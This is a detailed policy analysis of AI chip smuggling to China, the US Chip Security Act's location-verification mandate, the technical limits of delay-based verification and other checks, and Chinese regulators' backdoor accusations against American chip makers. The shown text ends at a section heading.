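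Other evidence in the paper varies in quality. A search of three Chinese websites found 132 listings for controlled chips or servers, many with photographs, but Grunewald and Fist warned that some were probably fake. They also noted that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, far more than its AI industry seemed to need. This is weak evidence, because Nvidia assigns revenue to the country it invoices, and it reported that goods shipped to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of its revenue. China's reliance on American chips also proves little by itself. Only two of 22 notable models developed in China by 2025 used Chinese chips for training, but Chinese companies had bought many American chips lawfully.

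Grunewald and Fist went further than their model supports when they wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, because a large part of the model's range lies below that number. Still, Epoch AI's later estimate for 2024 supports the general scale, at 169,000 chips with a 90 percent range of 66,000 to 440,000. Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from Grunewald and Fist, so the two estimates are not independent, but it gave more weight to a separate count of chips that had left lawful supply chains outside China.

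Officials had little chance of settling the matter themselves. BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly two Mandarin speakers on its staff as of May 2024. It spent about $55 million on enforcement that year, probably less than smugglers earned from three of the reported cases.

### The Singapore case and Nvidia's denial

In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three people, including one Chinese national, with fraud over the supply of servers. They later valued the transactions at $390 million. The servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and investigators suspected that the defendants had lied to the suppliers about the end users. Singapore does not enforce American export controls as such, so the alleged crime was deceiving the sellers. Prosecutors therefore didn't need to show that any chip had reached China, which nobody had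 publicly established at that stage.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went much further that May, telling reporters in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." He said that a Blackwell server system weighs nearly two tons and that Nvidia's customers understood the rules and monitored themselves.

The weight of a full rack is weak evidence about the smuggling of smaller servers, which smugglers had been relabelling as tea or toys. Nvidia was also poorly placed to give assurances about diversion. It had publicly maintained that it could not track its products after sale, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), so it would have little evidence of diversion whether or not it was happening. By then, journalists had published company names, prices and quantities, though no court had yet tested most of the claims.

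Later allegations cast more doubt on Huang's remark. US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company. According to Epoch AI's reading of the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, the weeks around his statement.

### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who had designed chips, told Reuters in early May 2025 that he wanted rules that would require checks that chips were where their export licences allowed, and would prevent chips without a proper licence from starting up. He thought the location checks were ready but that blocking startup needed more discussion with manufacturers.

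The bill that followed, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), mandated only the location check. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 8 May, and eight House members from both parties, including Foster, introduced a companion bill a week later. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that by then the Trump administration had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without announcing a replacement, and Trump was promising large numbers of AI chips to countries in the Middle East.

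The bill covers the chips and computers in four of BIS's control categories, plus any successor or substantially similar category. In practice, it covers products above the performance thresholds, such as the H100 and servers containing it. It probably would not have covered the H20.

The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered product before it is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would apply to a chip already abroad only when its owner next moved or sold it.

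The bill allows almost any method that is "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. It therefore cannot require a chip that does not exist yet, and the mandate could speed up invention mainly by persuading companies to have a method ready before Congress voted.

The bill does not specify how accurate the location must be, how often checks must take place, or any role for an independent verifier. The department could check ownership and location however it chose, and could keep a record of each covered product's current location and user. It would not have to show the results to anyone else.

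Separately, anyone holding an export licence or other authorisation must promptly tell BIS if they get credible information that a product is somewhere other than the place in the application, has gone to a different user, or has been tampered with. This duty was weakest on the most common smuggling route, which ran through apparently Malaysian companies. Exporters needed no licence to sell to these companies in May 2025, so there was no application to compare with the chip's real location.

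The bill would also give Commerce and the Defense Department a year to assess mechanisms other than location verification. Commerce could make suitable ones compulsory within two years of finishing the assessment. The House's *Chip Security Act* is nearly identical but gives the Defense Department no part in the assessment. Both versions list methods to prevent tampering, methods to verify a chip's workload (the computations it is running), and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips.

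Neither version of the bill mentions kill switches or geofencing (making a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area). The initial requirement needs neither, but remotely disabling a stolen chip is an obvious way to modify its functionality, and the bill would have let the department require it after the study. Foster had just told Reuters that he wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting. A foreign buyer reading the text in May 2025 could reasonably think that a kill switch might come later.

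### Arguments over the bill

Supporters argued that the technology was available and the need was urgent. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google already tracked the location of AI chips in its own data centres for security reasons. Fist, who had also helped write the CNAS proposal, conceded that timed network replies would only show roughly which country a chip was in. He thought this was still far more than BIS had, because it would separate chips that had very likely stayed put from those worth investigating. Some of the same people were behind both the smuggling estimate and the case for location checks, which is a reason to treat both with some care. The Malaysian case, however, supports Fist's argument without relying on the estimate.

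The bill's opening section also offers exporters a possible benefit in return, suggesting that better detection could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to friendly countries. The bill does not commit the government to either change, but it does require Commerce to send Congress recommendations.

Opponents' main objection was security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argued that location checks could weaken the chips and, in turn, the systems that run on them, including American allies' systems. Nvidia's slogan was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

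The added risk depends on the design. An H100 can already sign an attestation report, so a timed reply using the same key need not add much to the chip. But the software that answers the requests could have flaws, and a government database of where the world's AI chips are and who uses them would be a very attractive target for hackers. The bill requires officials to analyse new vulnerabilities and prioritise confidentiality, but only for the later mechanisms. It would impose the location check within 180 days without any such analysis. Opponents had a good case for closing that gap, though this is a narrower objection than calling location checks unsafe in general.

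Supporters of the Chip Security Act overstated its limits on kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the act "explicitly forbids" them and quotes a clause as proof, but the bill as introduced does not contain that clause. The clause appears in U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a draft dated 29 August. Bill Huizenga, the Republican who had introduced the House bill, tried to use this amendment to add the act to the annual defence bill. The clause says only that the act should not be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing. It would not stop the department from imposing either under other powers.

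The draft shows how far the sponsors had moved in under four months.

| | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Draft amendment, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for location verification | 180 days | 1 year |
| Products covered | Listed control categories | The same categories, limited to products marketed for AI data centres |
| Accepted methods | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism | The same, with examples: on-site audits, certification by a US-headquartered company that controls the chips, timed replies to a trusted server |
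| Location hardware built into the chip | Department could require it if feasible | Not required |
| Later study | Includes workload checks and modifying the functions of illicitly acquired chips | Omits both by name; still covers tamper prevention and "any other method" |
| Kill switches and geofencing | Not mentioned | Not required |

Most of these changes addressed objections from industry, and because the draft accepted an on-site audit, a company could comply without modifying the chip. The draft was still rough. It gave Commerce two years to finish its study but only one year to report the results to Congress, and a drafter's question about what record the department was supposed to keep remained in the text.

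### The AI Action Plan and the hidden trackers

On 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of policy recommendations for federal agencies. The plan recommended that the Commerce Department, with the White House science office, the National Security Council and industry, "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" to ensure that advanced chips were not in countries of concern. It also called for closer work with intelligence agencies and more end-use checks in countries with a high risk of diversion, especially those where BIS had no officer.

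The plan set no deadline and required nothing of any company, but it showed that the administration, like some members of Congress, had a stated interest in location verification. The phrase "new and existing" suggested that officials agreed with Foster about the technology. Nvidia could now expect questions about location verification even if the bill failed.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers, a long-established investigative tool, in some shipments of AI servers they thought were likely to be diverted to China. The shipments included Dell and Supermicro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. In one 2024 case, investigators put large trackers on the shipping boxes and hid smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

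A hidden tracker can help build a criminal case, but it follows a box or a server and does not show which chips are inside. It also stops being useful once somebody finds it. People in the trade told Reuters that resellers routinely searched for the devices, and according to court papers in a smuggling case that month, one suspect warned another to look carefully for a tracker. For Chinese buyers, the report was also evidence that American officials had concealed equipment in AI servers without the owners' knowledge.

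## How a chip's location can be checked, and how well it works

Supporters of the Chip Security Act mostly have in mind the timed reply, which is called delay-based location verification. Unlike a hidden tracker, it uses the chip itself, with the owner's knowledge. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes how the method could work for AI chips.

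### Timing a signed reply

A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce over the internet. The chip signs it with its own key, as in remote attestation, and the landmark times the exchange. The time limits the distance:

d ≤ v · t / 2

In this formula, d is the distance between the landmark and the chip, t is the time from sending the challenge to receiving the reply, and v is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. Dividing by two accounts for the round trip. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. The physical limit is its speed in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

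Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 8 milliseconds from a chip whose owner says it is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. The chip is at most 200 × 8 / 2 = 800 kilometres from the landmark if the signal travels at fibre speed, and at most 1,200 kilometres away if it travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre and at least 17 at the speed of light. It may not be in Kuala Lumpur, though, because the 800-kilometre circle also includes Singapore and much of Sumatra.

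The landmark's measurement also includes the time the chip spends computing, and an ordinary attestation report takes far too long. In *EnclaveX* (2026), 100 full attestations of a protected server with an H200 took an average of 1.16 seconds. At fibre speed, a delay that long would allow the chip to be up to 116,000 kilometres away, almost three times the Earth's circumference. Subtracting the average would not solve the problem, because the times had a standard deviation of 31 milliseconds, equivalent to 3,100 kilometres. The landmark has to time something much shorter, such as a single signature, or establish the chip's identity first and then time brief messages over the same encrypted connection.

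The second option needs care, because an accelerator usually reaches the internet through the server's main processor. A design note with no named author, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, specifies that this processor should only relay messages that the accelerator has signed. Otherwise, the processor could answer the timed messages by itself from Kuala Lumpur while the accelerator worked in Shenzhen. Requiring a new signature from the accelerator for each timed reply adds the trip to Shenzhen to the measured delay.

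### Slow replies and false alarms

A slow reply does not show where a chip is, because an owner can hold the reply back or send it through a distant city, and congestion can delay an honest owner's reply too. If the chip in Kuala Lumpur replied after 30 milliseconds, the limit at fibre speed would be 3,000 kilometres, a range that includes Shenzhen. But the chip could still be in Kuala Lumpur, with most of the 30 milliseconds spent in queues and detours.

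Internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, covering 11,050 kilometres when the two cities are about 7,500 kilometres apart. A round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. In that time, a signal at fibre speed could travel to any point on Earth and back.

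So a smuggler can keep a chip from being located without faking anything, by blocking the landmark's messages or never connecting the chip to the internet. The check clears chips that reply quickly, which leaves officials with a list of slow and silent ones. IAPS proposed a fixed time limit, after which officials would treat a chip as possibly being in a restricted country. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) pointed out that slowing replies to hide a chip's location would also produce a suspiciously large circle.

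How useful the list is depends on how many honest owners are on it. Suppose exporters have sent 100,000 chips to Malaysia and smugglers have moved 2,000 of them to China. If 5 percent of the remaining chips miss the time limit, the list has 6,900 entries, and about three in ten are smuggled chips. If half of the remaining chips miss it, the list has 51,000 entries, and about one in 25 is a smuggled chip. BIS has only a handful of officers in the region, so it couldn't investigate every chip on either list. It could look for whole orders that had stopped responding, since smugglers tend to move chips in batches.

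### Which speed to assume

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the speed v. After trying the method on real network times, IAPS estimated that if v is set to the physical limit of 300,000 kilometres a second, landmarks might fail to clear nearby chips more than half the time.

Its measurements from Japan show why. A one-way message between data centres in Tokyo and Osaka took 4.665 milliseconds. At fibre speed, this places a chip in Tokyo within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which excludes China. At the physical limit, the radius grows to 1,400 kilometres. Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so the honest owner in Tokyo would stay on the list. A message from Shanghai to Osaka took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a radius of 4,848 kilometres at fibre speed, so a chip in Shanghai would rightly stay on the list too.

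A system can instead assume a lower speed, based on measurements. In the unsigned note's design, landmarks regularly time messages to one another and fit a curve to the results, so that about 95 percent of the measured distances fall below it. This makes the circles much smaller. But the curve is based on ordinary internet connections, so an owner with a faster connection can keep a chip farther away than the curve indicates.

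One such connection is dark fibre, spare optical cable that its owner leases out. IAPS put the price of a single strand at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. At those rates, a line from Singapore to Shenzhen would cost about $160,000 to $2.4 million a month. A buyer with a shipment like the $120 million of H100s that left Malaysia in 2024 could afford that. Dark fibre carries signals no faster than other fibre does, so it would not defeat a speed limit of 200,000 kilometres a second. A radio or laser link might, but nothing would defeat a limit of 300,000, which is roughly the speed of light in a vacuum.

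Advocates often leave out this trade-off between precision and protection by the laws of physics. Dorsey (2026) wrote in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that attackers could add delay but not reduce it. The American Security Fund and GeoComply, a company that sells location technology, wrote in a 2026 paper that it is physically impossible to make a chip look closer than it is. Both statements hold for a system that uses the physical limit on signal speed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, however, has claimed a precision of about 50 miles (80 kilometres). At the physical limit, confirming that a chip is within 80 kilometres requires a reply in just over half a millisecond. According to *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), the connections between a computer and the network's main lines typically add about 5 milliseconds.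 A system therefore cannot offer both 50-mile precision and protection by the laws of physics unless the landmark is very close to the chip and directly connected to it.

### Using several landmarks

Each landmark's timing gives a circle that the chip must lie within, so timings from several landmarks place the chip where their circles overlap. The unsigned note recommends that each landmark send about 20 messages in a row and keep only the fastest reply, because queues delayed it least. The system would repeat the check over hours or days before flagging a chip. The note also cites experiments that located computers to within about 100 kilometres, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

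Those experiments took place in regions with dense networks and did not involve AI chips. Even that precision is too coarse near some borders. Gdansk in Poland is about 100 kilometres from the Russian city of Kaliningrad, so a chip's owner could move it from one city to the other without changing the result much.

Systems that estimate a chip's most likely position are also easier to mislead than those that only set a maximum distance. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which attackers added selective delays that moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. In a 2021 study, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks could shift the result by about 700 kilometres. For export controls, it is usually enough to check whether the chip replied quickly to a landmark in a permitted country. IAPS thought that a few dozen landmarks could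 be enough to do this worldwide, with a few on most continents and roughly one for each big city in East Asia.

### The H100 demonstrations

The method has been tried on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reported in 2025 that a successful demonstration used Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in Google's data centres, for its landmarks. This suggests that an operator could rent landmarks instead of building them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) calls the H100 prototype "rudimentary", while Dorsey and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cite the H100 work as evidence that the technology is ready.

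None of these accounts identifies who ran the demonstration, where the chips were, how quickly they replied or how large the errors were. They also disagree about precision, since Dorsey claims only that the method can identify a country. The demonstration is therefore evidence only that an H100's existing security features can take part in a timed exchange. It doesn't provide the false-alarm rate a regulator would need to set a time limit, which is how often a chip that is where its owner says it is, in Johor for example, fails the check over a normal data-centre connection.

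*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested location checks on a rented cloud machine with a GPU, timing its replies to landmarks (computers at known locations). Each timing limited how far the machine could be from a landmark. Together, these limits correctly allowed the real data-centre location but ruled out only nine of the 11 false ones. The test timed the machine as a whole and did not require the GPU to sign each reply. Purpose-built landmarks close to the chips should do considerably better, but nobody has published a test of them on AI chips at scale.

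The same researchers found that one of the 169 probes that responded had reported a physically impossible time because its operator had registered it in the wrong place. Their software discarded the reading. An export-control system would have to verify the locations of its landmarks before using them to locate chips.

Nvidia has also built its own delay-based check and demonstrated it privately as an optional software update for customers, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

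### Physical access to the key

Delay-based verification assumes that each private key exists in only one chip, but researchers with physical access to security hardware have extracted secret keys from it. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that Nvidia did not design the protected mode on its AI chips to withstand advanced physical attacks. With a copied key, an ordinary computer in Kuala Lumpur could respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. It would return valid signatures quickly, so the chip would pass the landmark's check.

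The check is still useful because each chip has its own key. A smuggler with 2,400 chips would have to extract 2,400 keys without destroying the chips, which are worth about $50,000 each. A small reseller would probably find that too difficult, but a state-backed buyer might manage it, so a regulator should treat a fast reply from such a buyer's chip as weaker evidence of its location.

Chip makers could protect the key better. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), stronger physical protection would make location checks much more trustworthy, even without other new features on the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that new chips with better security would take at least two years. A separate security module beside an existing chip might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce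 and fit. Owners would have to present their existing chips for fitting, which smugglers would not do.

Tee and Happel suggest replacing the key with a fingerprint. Tiny manufacturing differences make each GPU behave differently, so a verifier could record how a chip performs certain tasks before sale, then repeat the tasks later and compare the results. Across 480 runs on 24 H200s, they matched a single run to the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and made no errors when they used the better of two runs. But each run took about 2.9 seconds. A variation of only 1 percent in that time would be 29 milliseconds, equivalent to a distance error of 2,900 kilometres for a round trip over fibre. The method could help to identify chips during inspections well before it could support a timed check. Tee and Happel also have not yet shown that fingerprints stay the same as chips age, change temperature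 or travel.

### Other ways to find a chip

An internet address is the cheapest evidence of a chip's location and the easiest to fake. The chip's owner can relay traffic through a server in another country, and IAPS cites a demonstration of this kind of deception that cost less than $120. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) treats network evidence as a supplement to other checks.

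Satellite positioning is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres in most conditions, but the signals rarely get through data-centre walls. Researchers have also built a device for about $200 that fakes the signals. The unsigned note suggests using authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites at sites near borders. Owners would have to install antennas, and someone would still have to confirm that each antenna was in the same building as the chips.

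Other methods rely on documents and people. Avellar and Grunewald compared several that BIS or exporters could introduce within about a year. Grunewald works at IAPS, which proposed the delay-based method, so their assessment is not fully independent. The table combines their findings with those of IAPS and the technical papers.

| Method | Cost | Time to deploy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
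| Timed replies | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmarks | Six months to a year | Chips in transit or offline; copied keys; short moves across a border |
| Internet address | Almost nothing | Immediate | Any chip whose owner relays its traffic |
| Satellite positioning | A receiver and antenna at each site | Needs new hardware | Chips indoors; faked signals |
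| Export and inventory records | Low; software could do much of the review | Immediate | Forged papers; resale by foreign companies |
| Live video | Less than a visit | Up to a year | Staged rooms; synthetic video |
| Random return of chips | Shipping, a chip registry and secure storage | About a year | Replicas with copied serial numbers; chips outside the sample |
| Site visits by officials | High, for staff and travel | Already in use, in small numbers | Dummy servers; chips that leave after the visit |
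| Third-party audits | High per visit, but with little BIS staff time | About a year, once BIS accredits auditors | The same as official visits; auditors too close to their clients |

Estimates of the cost of timed replies have risen. In 2024, IAPS expected the whole system to cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer later reported an IAPS figure of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million in total, which is the annual range in the table. Cost is still a weak reason to reject the method, because even the top of that range is about half a percent of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in Hopper sales to China in one quarter.

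Site visits are less reliable than they appear. In the $2.5 billion diversion case, US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Supermicro took part in a scheme to deceive inspectors with dummy servers after the real servers had left for China. The dummies carried copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check on arrival that the representatives' credentials match those the company submitted in advance, and that the equipment works. The strongest check would be remote attestation from a running chip, because a dummy with a copied label cannot produce the right signature.

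Chips can also be moved after they pass an inspection. The American Security Fund and GeoComply cite a report in The Information that DeepSeek used thousands of Blackwell chips that had passed inspection in data centres abroad before smugglers dismantled the servers and shipped them to China. A monthly timed check would at least show that the chips had stopped responding.

Random returns avoid some of these problems. BIS would choose serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. If an owner had smuggled 10 percent of its chips, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip about 88 percent of the time. The disruption would be small. One American research centre with 1,056 Nvidia H100s and older data-centre GPUs already replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. However, BIS has no central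 registry of chips and owners to draw the serial numbers from, and embassy staff would have to learn to recognise replicas.

Avellar and Grunewald rate timed replies, random returns and site visits as highly effective, video as moderately effective and export records as the least effective. "Highly effective" means difficult to evade even for a well-resourced buyer with links to a state. They based these ratings on judgement rather than tests, and the rating for timed replies seems too high. Their paper describes how a buyer could evade the method by using private fibre or taking over landmarks, and IAPS wrote in 2024 that motivated and sophisticated adversaries could probably get around it. Their practical advice is more convincing. They recommend using timed replies continuously, following up suspicious results by video, and saving site visits for the cases that still look wrong.

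### CSET's recommendations

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, September 2026) reached a similar conclusion with more reservations. It judged methods by whether an outsider could verify the result, how accurate and secure the method was, and whether officials could repeat it. It gave its highest rating to timed replies combined with physical inspections to investigate leads. CSET considered timed replies more robust than other ways of locating a device, inventory tools, video, and requests to send in chips. Avellar and Grunewald had rated requests to send in chips as highly as timed replies. Timed replies also cost less than inspections as the number of chips grows.

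CSET expected location verification to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also warned that the method has serious shortcomings that limit its overall value and had received too little attention. This case is more cautious than the one advocates of the Chip Security Act usually make, and more convincing, given how little anyone has published about how the method performs on real chips.

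CSET's most useful proposal is for a single body to keep track of where each chip should be and check that it is there, however often it changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. CSET wants this because, under current US rules, Nvidia and the server makers are generally not responsible for what a reseller does with their chips unless they know the reseller plans to break the rules. After two or three sales, the company that made the original promise about a chip's location may also have no connection to its owner.

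It also recommends that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks and the servers that collect the results, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar and Grunewald would leave the landmarks to chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD. This would be quicker to set up, because the makers already control the firmware and keys. But a maker would be producing evidence against its own customers, and it loses sales when they turn out to be smugglers. An independent operator would give the US government better evidence, but it would do less to reassure a buyer in Beijing, whose chip would be receiving messages from another organisation answerable to that government.

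CSET would let companies choose their own method at first. After a test period, BIS could require whichever method worked best or keep the choice open. This would produce some of the missing performance data if BIS required companies to share their results. Without that requirement, each company could choose the check least likely to expose problems.

### The right place and the wrong customer

Avellar and Grunewald divide verification into three parts: where a chip is, who acquires or has access to it, and what they use it for. The table covers only the first. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, objected that a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The unsigned note explicitly excludes cloud customers from its design.

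Location checks do not show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press rejects location tracking for this reason, but it is a better reason to add other checks, because a regulator who does not know where a chip is has even less chance of learning who uses it. If location checks make smuggling harder, restricted companies will have more reason to rent chips abroad. BIS restricted large rentals of this kind in November 2026, so compliance now also depends on who the cloud customers are.

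Avellar and Grunewald propose checking users by having exporters investigate high-risk buyers more thoroughly before a sale. Exporters would collect the names of owners, directors and parent companies, compare them with US sanctions and export lists, and search company records for hidden links. Independent auditors could then check that exporters had done so. These checks can expose a shell company, but they depend on accurate corporate records and don't cover customers who arrive after the sale.

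Checks on how chips are used are even weaker. An auditor can ask whether a customer's line of business fits its demand for computing, but a front company can choose one that fits. Avellar and Grunewald see more promise in auditing how much computing a cloud company supplies to each customer. This amount is the number of chips multiplied by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the time they run. For example, a customer who ran 1,000 H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed for 30 days would have used about 10²⁴ operations on 16-bit numbers. The auditor would compare the total with the provider's bills and equipment logs.

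This shows how much computing was used and the name on the account, but not what the customer computed or for whom. A customer could also stay below any reporting threshold by dividing its work among several cloud providers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud.

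## 2023 to 2025: Beijing asks for proof that chips hold no backdoor

Chinese officials were questioning the security of American chips two years before any bill in Washington required a way to verify a chip's location. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) led most of these inquiries. It can bar a supplier from essential systems after a formal review, call a company in for talks, or quietly advise Chinese firms not to buy its products.

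### Reviews, summonses and quiet advice

Operators of critical information infrastructure (power grids, banks, telecoms and other systems the state considers essential) must apply for a cybersecurity review before they buy network products that might affect national security. DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, explained that each application covers one product for one use, so equipment approved for use in a factory could still be rejected for the electricity grid. An office within the CAC runs the reviews and consults 12 departments.

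The office has also started reviews on its own initiative. In July 2021 it opened one into the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi listed in New York. The published rules gave no clear grounds for the review, and regulators added them later that year. The case ended with a fine of about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion).

An American chip could fail a review even if inspectors could prove that it had no hidden functions. The review rules list illegal control of infrastructure as a risk, which would cover a backdoor or kill switch. They also list supply cutoffs for political, diplomatic or trade reasons, and US export controls create that risk for every advanced American chip.

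A summons for talks is milder and quicker. Officials call in a company to explain a problem and can order a fix. But Chinese law does not usually treat the summons itself as a penalty, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025).

Procurement guidance is harder to follow because officials often give it in meetings or unpublished notices, but some of it is public. In December 2023 a state testing centre listed 18 Chinese processors as "safe and reliable" for government computers. The Financial Times reported that companies had to give the centre their complete design documents and code, but that the main criterion was how much of the design and production took place in China. So China already had a body that reviewed processor designs, though a foreign chip was unlikely to meet its main criterion.

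### Micron, Intel and the trade associations

Micron, which makes memory chips, was the first American chip maker to go through a full review. The CAC opened the review on 31 March 2023 with a notice that gave its reasons in one sentence about supply chains, product risks and national security. Fifty-one days later it ruled that Micron had failed, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from the company. It named neither the risks it had found nor the products affected, according to South China Morning Post's *China fails Micron’s products in security review, bars some purchases*. The US Commerce Department replied that the claims had "no basis in fact", as Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023) reports, but the CAC had published no findings for it to rebut. Britain's inspectors, by contrast, had published the number of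 outdated software copies they found in Huawei's equipment.

Commentators offered political explanations for the decision. DigiChina cited Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, who pointed to chip supply shocks caused by changing US export rules. Chinese trade media accused Micron of lobbying for those rules. Trivium China's *Cybersecurity Association of China calls for cybersecurity review into Intel* (2024) describes the review as a means of political pressure. Because the review rules count unreliable supply as a risk, the CAC could have failed Micron without finding a flaw in any of its chips. Chinese companies other than the operators covered by the decision also became wary of Micron.

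The case against Intel was much more technically detailed. On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China called for a review of Intel's products. The association is an industry body, but Sun noted for TMTPost that the CAC supervises it. China Daily's *Chinese cyber association calls for review of Intel products* lists GhostRace, NativeBHI and Indirector among the flaws the association cited. University researchers had already published all three. Each exploits the way a processor guesses which instructions will come next and starts on them early, which can leave traces of one program's secrets where another program can find them. The flaws are real, but they look like side effects of making processors fast, and GhostRace also affected other makers' processors.

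The association had a stronger case against the Management Engine, a small separate processor inside Intel's chips. It runs its own firmware, can work while the main processor is off, and lets IT staff control business computers remotely. The association called it a backdoor and suspected Intel of working with the US National Security Agency (NSA), Geopolitechs reported. Intel keeps the firmware's source code secret, so ordinary owners could not inspect it, and they could not easily disable the engine either. In 2017 a Russian security firm found an undocumented setting that turns most of the engine off, which Intel said it had added for customers in a US government security programme. But nobody showed that the NSA had used the engine to enter Chinese computers.

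Other complaints, such as those about Intel's conduct over Xinjiang and the way its accounts listed Taiwan, were unrelated to security. Intel issued a statement the next day, according to Pandaily's *Intel Responds to Accusations of “Cybersecurity Threat” Warned by Chinese Authorities*. By the end of July 2025, the Chinese government had taken no substantial action.

On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls again, four Chinese trade associations for semiconductor, internet, telecoms and car companies advised caution in buying American chips, which they said were no longer safe or reliable. The associations published no flaws or test results, and complained mostly that changing US rules had made supplies unpredictable. The American chip makers' association called the safety claim inaccurate.

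### The summons of 31 July 2025

Nvidia came under Chinese scrutiny during a thaw in trade relations. In mid-July 2025 the US government let the company resume H20 sales to China, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the news in Beijing. US cabinet members publicly said the H20 was far from advanced and argued that selling it could slow Huawei's growth, which made Chinese commentators more suspicious of the offer. On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that manufacturers might have built backdoors into foreign chips and could activate them with a remote signal. It suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic chips.

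The CAC summoned Nvidia ten days later. In its notice, translated by Geopolitechs, it wrote that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, that US lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". Nvidia had to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20s it sold in China and submit supporting material. The official English version, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), was more cautious about the first claim, with the chips described as having "been alleged" to pose serious risks.

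The notice contained no test result, firmware version or description of a hidden function, and the CAC did not identify the experts. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told the Financial Times that he was sceptical, citing the lack of detail. tboverse's *China claims Nvidia built backdoor into H20 chip designed for Chinese market* reproduces the Financial Times report.

Even if a technology is mature, the H20 may not contain it. The closest public match to the CAC's claim is Congressman Bill Foster's view that location checks were ready, though not start-up blocks. Foster had not reported finding either function in an H20. The CAC was close to right about location checks, since Nvidia had built an optional one by December 2025, but no comparable evidence has appeared for remote shutdown.

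The CAC cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Each lets officials summon a company over a significant risk and require it to remove the risk. The summons provisions cover companies that run networks or process data, which does not describe a chip seller well, but the Cybersecurity Law separately requires suppliers to fix flaws in their products and report them. The maximum fine for a company under that provision was 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. Officials did not mention a review like Micron's, which would have been a much greater threat to Nvidia because it had made $17 billion from China in its previous financial year.

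In this case, unlike Micron's, Beijing used an American verification proposal, the Chip Security Act, as grounds for suspicion. The bill had not advanced since its introduction and probably did not cover the H20, but a Chinese regulator could reasonably ask whether a company facing such a law had already prepared for it.

### Nvidia's denial and the Clipper chip

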